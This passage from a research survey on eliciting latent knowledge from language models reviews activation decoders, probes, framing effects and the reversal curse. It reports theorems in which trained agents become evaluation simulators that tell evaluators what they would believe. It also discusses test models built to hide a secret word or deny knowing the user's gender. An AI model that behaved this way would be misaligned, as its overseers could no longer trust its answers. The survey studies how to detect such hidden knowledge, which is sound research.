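Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward that training maximises. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent can observe when it decides.

One example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine, Y, affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly. The reward cannot depend on Y itself, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the reward.

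An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the agent's best guess. If o is what the agent observes and Pr_A gives the probabilities in its own model of the world, the answer y is honest when

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

A referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report can be honest without being truthful.

Friedl and colleagues then compare honest agents with an "evaluation simulator", a generalised human simulator that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. They prove two main results about agents that behave optimally under every change in the environment that the theorem considers. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent becomes an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent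 between equally capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer might label every program in the training set correctly but miss subtle bugs in later ones. An agent that finds the bugs and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict would do equally well in training.

The second theorem shows only that methods with no preference among agents that do equally well cannot guarantee an honest agent. ARC's time penalties are meant to create such a preference, so the theorem does not rule them out.

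The definition of honesty also applies whether or not the agent has computed the answer. It refers to the probabilities that follow from the agent's model, and Friedl and colleagues assume that agents make the best possible use of their models. In the door example, "south" is the honest answer if the predictor's model includes the door. By the same standard, which again assumes logical omniscience, an agent that sees the number N would have to state its prime factors to be honest, since N determines them. An agent cannot decline to answer in this framework, because every answer names a value.

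If the predictor's model has no variable for the door, the definition doesn't determine whether an answer about the door is honest. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the world have the same variables, and they list as a limitation that it's unclear what would count as an honest answer about a missing variable.

### Training a language model to read activations

Researchers have trained reporters for existing language models. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the decoder) to answer questions about activations from the original model (the target). They inserted the target's layer 15 activations at the start of the decoder's network, followed by a question in ordinary language.

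To create 16,732 training examples, Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-preview write instructions, user messages and replies that followed the instructions. A typical instruction is to talk like a pirate, and a typical message is a question about the colour of the sky. o1-preview also wrote questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour, such as how it would speak. The decoder could often have read the instruction directly from the activations at the instruction's tokens, so the researchers sometimes gave it only the activations from the user's message. Those activations still contain traces of the instruction because the message comes after it.

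The decoder answered questions about six kinds of facts, such as an athlete's sport or a country's currency, using activations from a phrase that named the subject. Its accuracy averaged about 70%, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes, a method that inserts activations into a copy of the model without extra training. In another test, the target model was instructed to play one of 25 scientists. The decoder received only the activations of the user's messages, while GPT-4 had the full conversation, but the decoder identified the scientist more often, by 18.7 percentage points.

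The target in these tests processes its text without access to the decoder's question, as in ARC's setting. But the correct answers in the training data describe the instruction and the reply that o1-preview wrote, and were not obtained by examining what the target had represented. A decoder that reads "pirate" from the activations and infers how a pirate would talk scores as well as one that reads the target's plan for its reply. Pan and colleagues warn that they may be training the decoder to hallucinate, because nobody has ground-truth labels for activations.

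### Answers from the text or from the decoder

If the decoder says that LeBron James plays basketball, it may have found "basketball" in the target's activations, or it may have found only the name and supplied the sport from its own weights. The decoder started as a copy of the target, so its weights hold much the same facts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests these possibilities.

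Li and colleagues gave the original phrase and the question, but no activations, to an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It averaged 64% on the six kinds of facts, the same as a LatentQA decoder that read the activations. With Ministral-8B, the model given only the text scored 68% and the decoder 61%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's layer-15 activations. An ordinary Llama given only this reconstruction matched or beat the decoder on four of the six kinds. High scores on this benchmark are therefore little evidence that a decoder reads anything beyond the text, which the researcher already has.

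For a stricter test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, and the decoder named the person's country correctly 72% of the time. It had apparently been guessing from the names, because its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people. With invented names and attributes, it scored zero on all six attributes.

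They then taught the decoder the invented facts too, using a larger set of people and fewer possible attributes. Averaged over the six attributes, the decoder was right about 24% of the time on activations from a target that knew the people and about 27% of the time on activations from a target that had never learned about them. The decoder must have recognised the names and answered from the facts it had been taught, or guessed, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

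These failures are partly ambiguous. A logistic probe on the target's activations averaged only about 25%, so the activations may have contained little about the attributes. The target might retrieve someone's favourite food only when asked about it. If so, the decoder's error was to answer when the activations didn't contain the information.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. They added yes-no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task in which the oracle sees activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after them. That brought the total to about a million examples. If v is an activation from the target and h the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token, they replace h with

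h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This gives every inserted activation a standard strength, whatever layer or model it came from. The prediction task needs no human labels, but it also trains the oracle to reconstruct the surrounding text, the skill that complicates the interpretation of such decoders.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their own dataset of 100 invented people, whose attributes were also shuffled. The oracle was trained on the original model's activations and then read those of a fine-tuned copy, so its own weights could not have contained the facts. The target's text was only "My name is" followed by the name. On questions such as the person's favourite food, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for open-weight models, and it reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

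Oracles can recover some facts that are in neither the text nor their own weights. But when Karvonen and colleagues asked the fine-tuned open-weight models open-ended questions directly, the models were right more than 80% of the time. They could answer most questions about a person even when their activations revealed little to the oracle. The models may retrieve most attributes only when asked, or the attributes may already be in the activations in a form the oracle could not read. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

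Some of the oracles' successes are on models that Cywiński and colleagues had built for *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (2025), to test methods on knowledge that a model uses but will not state. Some of these models give hints about a secret word without saying it. Others adapt their replies to the user's gender but deny knowing it, and a third group follows a hidden rule encoded in the prompt. A method succeeds if it identifies the secret. The experimenters can check the answers because they chose the secrets, but this is impossible for most questions about real latent knowledge.

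According to Karvonen and colleagues, the best earlier methods that used the models' internals relied on the logit lens for the secret word and the hidden rule, and on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, for the user's gender. The oracles did better on all three tasks, scoring 21% against 4% on the secret word and 59% against 52% on the hidden rule. They matched or beat the best methods that used only the models' text on two of the three tasks.

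These secrets test whether a reporter can find something the model is hiding, rather than something it has not computed. Each model needs its secret to produce its replies. The activations also came from prompts that tried to draw the secret out, so they already reflected the query. A fair test of the door problem would use a fact that the target could work out but does not need while processing the prompt.

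In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues removed much of the text's influence. They ran an original model and a fine-tuned version on the same innocuous prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. From the oracle's descriptions of the difference, an AI auditor could typically tell what the fine-tuning had been about, such as risky financial advice. An earlier method did equally well, but it needed tuning for each task.

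### When the oracle should say nothing

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly because they were not trained to express uncertainty. An oracle asked about a variable the target has not computed will therefore probably still give an answer.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this guessing and make the answers less vague. They suspected that many LatentQA questions asked for information that the activations did not contain, which would teach the decoder to guess. To replace these questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

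On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. But Sonnet only judged whether the answer was likely to be in the activations, and nobody checked that it was there. If the target had not yet worked out what it would write next, the example still rewarded a lucky guess. The oracles still hallucinate often.

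A simple remedy is to ask the oracle the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement is a useful sign of confidence, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. An oracle will give consistent answers whether it reliably infers "south" from the lock and the time or reliably guesses "north".

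Several controls can help identify the source of a reporter's answer. The baselines for text and for the reporter's own knowledge come from Li and colleagues, and the other controls follow from the clamp and the random-seed counterexample.

| Possible source of the answer | Control | Expected result if this is the source |
|---|---|---|
| The text the target read | Give the text, or a reconstruction of it, to a similar model that sees no activations | That model answers about as well |
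| The reporter's own weights | Test facts that only the target has learned, and facts that only the reporter has learned | The reporter misses the target's facts and states its own |
| The reporter's inference from ingredients | Replace only the part of the activations that would carry a finished answer | The reporter's answer stays the same |
| An arbitrary use of the activations | Insert activations from a run in which the fact is different | The answer changes, but often not to the other run's fact |

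The box texts would be good for testing this on an answer that the target has probably not computed. A researcher could stop the text before the query, give the activations to a reporter and ask what Box 3 contains. A correct answer alone would be little evidence that the target had computed it, since the reporter could reconstruct the text and solve the problem itself. But CodeLlama-13B usually makes the mistake of leaving the hat out of Box 3 if the text has removed "the hat" from Box 0. If a reporter solves such texts correctly when it reads them as text, but leaves out the hat when it reads CodeLlama's activations after the query, it is probably reporting CodeLlama's conclusion. The same omission would be harder to interpret before the query, because the removal tag is already present at the word "hat". The reporter could be reading contents that CodeLlama has already worked out, or applying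 the tag itself.

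## Whether the framing of a query changes what is computed

Someone can ask for the same fact before or after a text, in another language, or halfway through a role-play. Elga and Rayo would give each of these elicitation conditions its own row in an access table, but different processes inside the model can produce the same change in answer from one row to another.

### Selecting, computing and wording an answer

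Suppose a text says that a warehouse holds 17 crates with 43 apples in each, and that the owner believes there are 16 crates. A model should answer 731 if asked how many apples the warehouse holds, and 688 if asked how many the owner believes it holds.

The model may have computed both products by the end of the text and use the query only to select one. To test this, a researcher could find the directions that carry 688 before the query and replace the activations along them with those from a text where the owner believes there are 15 crates. If so, the answer about the owner should change to 645, and the answer about the warehouse should stay the same.

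The framing may instead change which computation runs. The model would then keep the numbers 17, 16 and 43 and multiply only after the query mentions the warehouse or the owner. Before the query, the model has not computed a product, so only replacing the numbers would change the answer. After the query, the activations should contain 688 only if the question was about the owner.

The framing may also change only how the answer is written. If the query asks for the number in words instead of digits, the model can compute 731 in the same way and write it differently. The directions that represent the product should then work in both formats, so copying the activations along them from a run that answers in digits into one that answers in words should make the model write the first run's number in words.

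If reframing a query changes a model's answer, the model may have computed a new answer or selected one it had already computed. The changed answer alone does not show which happened. Changing the request inside the model, as Wei and colleagues did with their request direction, does not show this either.

### Asking before the text and after it

Because of causal masking, a query placed after the text can affect only the activations from the query onwards. If the query comes first, it can affect every later activation, so the model could compute one product as it reads and ignore the other.

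Gupta and Durrett (2019) described an early test of this in *Effective Use of Transformer Networks for Entity Tracking*. They fine-tuned GPT, an early decoder-only model, to judge whether a given ingredient is present at each step of a recipe, either by itself or in a mixture. In one arrangement, the network processed the recipe without any input indicating which ingredient the question was about. A small added component then combined the ingredient's name with the network's output. Two versions of this scored 67.6 and 68.0 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. A rule that marks an ingredient as present from its first mention onwards scored 74.6.

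The scores rose to between 79.3 and 82.0 when the name was part of the network's input. The first arrangement had also been trained on the task, which rewarded making each ingredient's state easy to read from the recipe's activations. The states were still not easy to read, at least with a readout as simple as a linear layer or one step of attention.

The position of the name mattered much less. The two versions with the name first scored 80.2 and 82.0, and the two with the name last scored 79.3 and 81.4. One of the name-last versions repeated the name after every step, so later steps could use it, and this version doesn't isolate the effect of position. Even so, the network seems to have done most of the useful computation once it had both the recipe and the name, regardless of their order.

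The task may have limited how large the difference could be. When the model was given the ingredient's name first but could read only the current step, it still scored 71.7, and removing the verbs lowered its score more than removing the other ingredients did. Tracking is required when an ingredient is used again as part of a mixture, and in those cases the model was right only 51% of the time. Gupta and Durrett concluded that it relied mostly on surface clues.

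In newer models, the order of a prompt's parts can greatly affect the answer, as Leviathan and colleagues' experiments with repeated prompts showed. But those experiments measured only answers, so they do not show what the models computed differently. For a more direct test, a researcher could put the question "After these changes, what does Box 1 contain?" before the box texts and repeat Tang and colleagues' probes after each operation. If the contents of Box 1 were readable at those points only when the question came first, the framing would have changed the computation.

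### Conversations that reverse a probe

A long conversation before a question is also part of the query's framing, even if the question itself stays the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B yes-no questions with and without a conversation before them. They attached each possible answer in turn, recorded the activations at "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer was true. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one. A negative total means the probe scores the false answers as more factual.

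The researchers began with a short prompt telling the model that it was "opposite day", followed by two wrongly answered examples. This reversed the readings of a probe trained without the prompt. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions also fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe could have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true. The researchers therefore included opposite-day prompts in the training data for later probes, with labels for what was true.

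They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe's readings on general questions stayed roughly the same, but its readings on questions about the conversation's topic reversed. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

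| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not applicable | 0% |

The chakras conversation is useful partly because the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is open to dispute. The pattern also held under several changes to the experiment. A live conversation with Gemma, using nearly the same user messages, had similar effects to the replayed one. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, where a probe could first reliably detect factuality, and stayed fairly consistent in later layers, so the conversation probably changed more than the final choice of words.

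Several other results suggest that the role the model is playing matters. In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun caused little change, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma caused somewhat more, though much less than the conversations. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the readings moved substantially back towards the correct answers, but not far enough for the probe to separate true answers from false ones better than chance. The readings on general questions also became weaker, though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

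The effect was smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a conversation, so the researchers could not repeat the main test. CCS probes did no better than the supervised ones, and after a conversation they often fell below chance even on general questions.

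These results show that the probe does not measure the same thing in every conversation. They do not show whether Gemma still represents the true answer about chakras somewhere else. The rapid switching in the argument is equally consistent with a model that represents both speakers' answers and selects one, and with a model that works out a new answer for each speaker. Mallen and colleagues found that their quirky models often represented the correct answer while giving Bob's wrong one. Testing whether Gemma does the same would require a probe trained on truth labels across many role-plays and tested on a role-play excluded from its training.

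### The angle between two truth directions

The probe's reversal has a simple geometric meaning. Let w be the probe's direction, and let v be the activation for a true answer minus the activation for the false one. The difference between the two scores is

w · v = ‖w‖ ‖v‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and v. The probe separates true from false answers well when θ is small, fails when it is 90 degrees, and ranks the answers backwards when it is larger.

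Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured a related angle in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model to support or refute it, with or without a relevant passage. They took the last activation before each reply and subtracted the activation for the false reply from that for the true one. At every layer, they measured the angle between the resulting vectors with and without the passage.

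The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers. The angle between them was smallest in middle layers, though never zero, and then stayed similar or grew again. It was smallest at around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

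Some of this change has little to do with the passage's content. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a contradictory passage turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did, depending on the kind of random text, but a supportive passage turned it less than unrelated Wikipedia text did. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, relevant passages usually turned it no further than random ones, though contradictory passages often did.

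Calling these vectors truth directions is also a problem. For a true statement, the calculation subtracts "refute" from "support", and for a false statement it does the reverse. Each statement has the same label with and without the passage, so if every label were wrong, both vectors would reverse and the angle between them would stay the same. The angle shows that context changes how a model represents the choice it has been told to make. Steering along these vectors reliably changed the models' outputs, as one would expect if they represent that choice. The conversation study is better evidence about truth, because its probe learned one direction from many questions with known answers.

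### The same answer in different coordinates

A probe's direction can stop working even if the model's answer has not changed. For example, if asking in French shifts all activations in the same way, a probe trained on English queries may misread them even though the model represents the same facts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tried to separate such shared shifts from changes in how the model represents particular facts. They tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, using 76,766 queries that varied the wording, format, context or language.

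For each item, they averaged the activations just before the answer under each framing, after mapping them into a space common to all layers. They then fitted one map for each framing,

A(x) = sRx + b,

where s changes the scale, R rotates or reflects, and b shifts every activation by the same amount. The map had to bring the reworded versions of many items as close as possible to the originals. On items left out of the fitting, it removed 93.2% to 95.8% of the squared distance. Most of the change was therefore common to all items, as one would expect if the model kept the same answers in moving coordinates.

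However, the remaining few per cent can still be large compared with the distances between facts. Shi and colleagues divide the remaining distance by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind, such as the birthplaces of two people. If d is the result averaged over layers, their stability score is

1/(1 + d),

which equals 0.5 when an item has moved as far from its original position as another item typically lies from it. In nine of the 16 models, the average score for facts was below 0.5. A fact's representation in these models often moved a long way even after the correction. This need not mean that the answer changed, because the activation also contains much besides the answer.

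The average scores for mathematics were all above 0.5, but the models had to reason in writing on those problems. The measured activations came before that reasoning, so they may not have contained an answer.

Of the questions Qwen2.5-7B first answered correctly, it later answered 83.8% of the more stable ones correctly under other framings, compared with 66.3% of the less stable ones. This could be because better-known facts are both more stable and easier to recall. A patching experiment provides causal evidence, though mainly about the last step. In the last quarter of the network, replacing the activation at the final position of a reworded query with the one from the original question restored the right answer at a rate of 0.87, compared with 0.07 when the activation came from a different question of the same kind. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the network, the rates were 0.38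 with the original question and 0.36 with a different one, so the activation at that position did not yet carry much information specific to the question.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found similar evidence for shared content in different coordinates. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they calculated

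δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where the probabilities are those of the model continuing with one verdict or the other. The model counts as committed once δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88, and never switches sides again before the verdict.

On average, the model committed to a verdict 17 to 20 tokens before stating it, including when the instructions were different or "affirmative" and "negative" replaced "yes" and "no". On a task that compared two sums, the average was 31 tokens. The model sometimes committed to a wrong answer, so δ tracks what the model will say rather than what is true. δ also measures a disposition, namely which verdict the model would give if it had to continue with one immediately, so calculating it is itself a kind of query.

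Zhang and colleagues found that linear readouts trained on one set of instructions predicted δ well from the activations, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. A readout trained on several framings together also did well. But when they tested readouts on a wording left out of training, the correlation fell to 0.38–0.44. The same information was available under each framing, but the direction that encoded it depended on the wording.

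Adjusting the activations for differences in average and scale did not repair the readouts. This is compatible with the success of Shi and colleagues' maps. Those maps could also rotate the activations, and the researchers fitted them by matching the same items under both framings. Zhang and colleagues note that stronger methods of this kind might have helped in their experiment too.

### Different measures of confidence

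If a model has one belief about an answer, different measures of its confidence might be expected to rise and fall together. They did not in Tran (2026), *Not One Belief*, which followed models through short conversations about trivia and other questions. After the first answer, the user asked again, agreed, or challenged the answer while proposing a wrong or a right one. The study compared four measures:

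- The confidence that the model states as a number.
- The likelihood of its answer, based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.
- A linear probe trained to tell right from wrong first answers, then left unchanged for the rest of the conversation.
- P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions.

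| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Challenges the answer and proposes a wrong one | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Challenges the answer and proposes the right one | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Asking the model again corrected none of its wrong answers, but the probe's score rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer, so the probe seems to have tracked the model's final answer. After the user proposed a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

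Tran rightly argues that measures which respond to different messages and disagree on the same transcript cannot all estimate a single underlying confidence, but one of them still could. P(True) ranked answers about equally well before and after the wrong proposal, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86. A model could have one belief that P(True) tracks fairly well and the other measures track badly. But P(True) comes from a new question about the answer, so the model may have computed the judgement only for that question.

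The probe result is also fragile. When Tran tested probes on questions outside their training data, the rise on wrong answers held up in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Llama-3-8B, but not in four other models. One of the two preregistered hypotheses failed and the other was inconclusive, so the comparison of measures is exploratory.

The actual answers depended mostly on whether the user's message contained a candidate answer. Stating the right answer, without saying that the model was wrong, corrected 57 of its errors, and stating a wrong one made 77 correct answers wrong. Telling the model only that it was wrong corrected 12 errors and made 71 correct answers wrong. A model that changes its answer after a user's suggestion may therefore be copying the suggestion without changing any judgement about the fact. Experiments on framing should keep the candidate answers in the prompt the same,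 or copying can look like a change of belief.

### One belief or several

One interpretation of these results is that a model has a single belief about each question, which probes track badly when the framing changes. The best evidence for this is the shared maps, in which a single correction for each framing moved most of the activations for thousands of items back towards their original positions. That would be surprising if the model formed unrelated answers under each framing. The general questions in the conversation study also support this interpretation, since both the answers and the probe readings remained stable through long and strange conversations.

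The other reading is that, for some questions, the model has no belief independent of the framing. The chakras conversation is the strongest evidence for this. Gemma's answers and the probe's readings reversed together on that topic while general questions were mostly unaffected, so no single map applied to all activations could undo the change. The probe had also learned to ignore one way of inverting the model's answers. Gemma might still represent the truth about chakras while playing a role, though this has not been shown. If none of its answers or later computations in the conversation depended on that representation, it is hard to see what would make it the model's real belief.

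The first reading seems more plausible when the question is about a well-known fact and the change is in wording, format or language. For questions about a role the model has taken on, the evidence favours the second reading, but not decisively. A useful test would be to stay within the chakras role-play and request advice that depends on whether chakras have physical effects, without mentioning chakras. If the advice relied on the true answer while direct questions got the false one, the model would have access to both, and the framing would at least partly select between them.

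Either reading is a problem for someone who trains a probe under one framing and uses it under another. A shift shared by all activations adds a constant to every score, so a fixed threshold can classify every statement as true or every statement as false, although comparing a statement with its negation may still work. A rotation can weaken the probe or reverse its predictions. Running the same questions under both framings and fitting a map between the two sets of activations may correct these problems. Fitting the map requires pairing each question's activations across the two framings, but it doesn't require labels for which answers are true.

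That correction would fail for a change like the one in the chakras conversation. A map fitted on general questions would leave the topic questions reversed, and the probe would appear to work when checked on general questions. The check has to use questions about the topic, asked in the same conversation, with answers people already know. This is possible for chakras, but not for a topic on which people can't verify any of the model's answers.

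## Whether there can be knowledge that no query elicits

If a model's answer depends on how someone asks, some of what it knows might not come out however anyone asks. This claim has four versions, from weakest to strongest:

1. No ordinary question elicits the fact, that is, no plain question that the model answers at once.
2. No question of any kind elicits it unless the model first reasons in writing.
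3. No question elicits it, even with written reasoning, unless someone trains the model further.
4. Nothing elicits it at all.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

A trivial objection to all four is that some prompt will make a model say almost anything. If someone tells an obedient model to repeat "The code of the safe is 417", it will give the right code whether or not it has ever come across it, because the prompt contains the answer.

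This can also happen less visibly. Suppose the code is one of 1,024 equally likely numbers, and a researcher has 1,024 prompts that each make the model output a different one. The prompts may look like nonsense and contain no digits. A researcher who knows the code can go through the list, find the prompt that produces it, and present that prompt as the question that elicits the code. This works even if the model has never seen the code, because choosing one of 1,024 prompts can convey

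log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits,

which is exactly enough to name one of 1,024 answers. A shorter list supplies less. With 32 prompts the researcher can convey at most 5 bits, and can find a suitable prompt for at most 32 of the 1,024 codes. That is still 32 times better than a single guess.

To state the requirement in general, let Y be the answer, W the model's weights, Q the query and R the reply. The reply depends only on the query and the weights, apart from any randomness in sampling, so

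I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; Q, W) = I(Y; W) + I(Y; Q | W).

The first term on the right is what the weights contain about the answer. The second is what the choice of query adds for someone who already has the weights. For the safe, the first term is 0 and the second is 10 bits. A reply is good evidence of what the model knows only if

I(Y; Q | W) = 0,

which means that the researcher must choose the query without using the answer. Checking that the query's text looks innocent is not enough, since the nonsense prompts would pass that check.

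The same condition applies to any training data used to elicit a fact. Researchers usually meet it by training on questions about some people or objects and testing on others. Taking many samples and counting a success if any of them is right breaks the condition, because someone who knows the answer has to pick out the right sample. Picking one of 50 samples can supply up to 5.6 bits of information, and picking one of 1,000 almost 10. Asking every question on a fixed list is allowed, as long as researchers choose which reply to believe without using the right answer.

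The condition has two limits. First, it has to be applied to usable information rather than information in Shannon's sense, because a number determines its prime factors, and so a prompt that names one adds no Shannon information. Second, training that meets the condition can still teach a new skill. A model that learns long multiplication from some products may then get right other products that it could not have worked out before.

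### Facts that a model recalls in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 of these facts the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. The largest GPT-3 model then answered new questions with this accuracy:

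| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the facts were stated with the name first, prompting with the description made the right name no more probable than a random name from the training set. More data and a different model family did not help. Models can easily reverse such a sentence when it is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in recalling it from the weights.

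GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of queries, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of them, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. This comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which order GPT-4's training data put the names in, and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

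The ordinary question "Who is Daphne Barrington?" elicits the fact about her, but someone who has only the description cannot ask it without already knowing the answer. They are in a similar position to a person asking Jack who lives in apartment 23-H. If they have a list of all the celebrities, they can ask about each in turn and compare the replies with the description. This meets the condition, since the list is the same whatever the answer is, but it takes many queries when the list is long.

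In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once reversed, while keeping chosen phrases such as names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Because the reversed text gives the fact in the direction needed to answer the later question, the result shows how to store a fact in both directions, but it is little evidence about whether a model trained only on the forward text already contained the reverse.

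### Facts that a model has memorised but cannot extract

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) report a more extreme case in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half. Nearly all the attributes had been chosen independently at random, so the fine-tuning answers contained no information about the people in the test.

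When each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. They also learned the answers to questions about the half of the people who were in the fine-tuning data. On questions about the other half, they were right only 9.7% of the time, mostly because of birth dates, which came directly after the name. Larger models and more passes over the biographies did not solve the problem. But when each person had five biographies with different wordings and shuffled sentences, accuracy on the other half rose to 96.6%.

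Probes suggest why. In the models trained on one biography per person, a nearly linear probe identified a person's employer with about 2% accuracy until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to almost 100%. In the models trained on varied biographies, accuracy was close to 100% from the earliest position tested, before the text had given any of the six attributes. The models trained on one biography per person had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person.

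The biography's own first four sentences, followed by the beginning of the fifth, do elicit this knowledge, although at first it seems that neither questions nor further training can. That query meets the condition, because the birth date, birth city, university and major reveal nothing about the employer. Someone asking would need to know those details and their exact wording, but the model might be able to supply them. Given only the name, it could recite the biography from the start, with each sentence providing the context for the next. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models to answer immediately. If recitation works, the model can give the employer after writing some other text first, and the experiment gives little support to the claim that further training is necessary.

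### Facts that a model does not combine without writing them down

A model may know two facts, such as who a singer's husband is and where he was born, and still fail to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this with invented facts that four models, including GPT-4o, had learned separately through fine-tuning. The models recalled each fact perfectly and combined them well when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, neither their accuracy nor the probability they gave to the right answers was better than chance.

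This does not hold for all pairs of facts. In Shalev Merin's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B went from a city to its country and then to that country's capital without writing the country. Those facts occur in many contexts in ordinary training data, whereas the invented facts did not. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier findings that, even for real facts, models often retrieve the linking entity correctly but do not use it in their later layers.

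In a companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found the same difficulty with a single fact. They took a model trained on the varied biographies, which could give nearly everyone's birth date and major, and fine-tuned it to say whether a person was born in an even month. After training on 10,000 people, it was right 75.9% of the time when it answered directly and 94.2% of the time when it could write the month first. After 50,000 people, the figures were 95.3% and 99.5%. So the model could learn to answer without writing the month, but it needed far more examples than sorting twelve months into odd and even would seem to require.

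Comparing two people's majors was much harder. Each of the 100 majors had an arbitrary rank, and after training on 50,000 people the model picked the person with the higher-ranked major 53.9% of the time, against 50.5% for a constant guess. When it wrote both majors down first, its accuracy was 99.6%. Even after practice with written steps, its accuracy without them was only 55.0%.

This is probably because a model often completes recall only in its later layers, which leaves few layers for using the result. Once the model has written "October", the month enters the first layer as an ordinary token and the whole network can process it. If this explanation is right, the model never had a hidden answer about whether the month was even. In the terms of algorithmic knowledge, it knows the answer when it has enough computation to write the month first, but not when it is limited to a single pass.

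### What written reasoning recovers

Reasoning should help with questions that take several steps, but Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that it also helps with simple questions about a single fact. They tested three models on two sets of questions with reasoning switched on and off, drew up to 100 answers to each question, and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. The measure relies on a grader who knows the answer to pick out the right sample, but this is equally true with reasoning on and off, so the grader's help cannot explain the difference.

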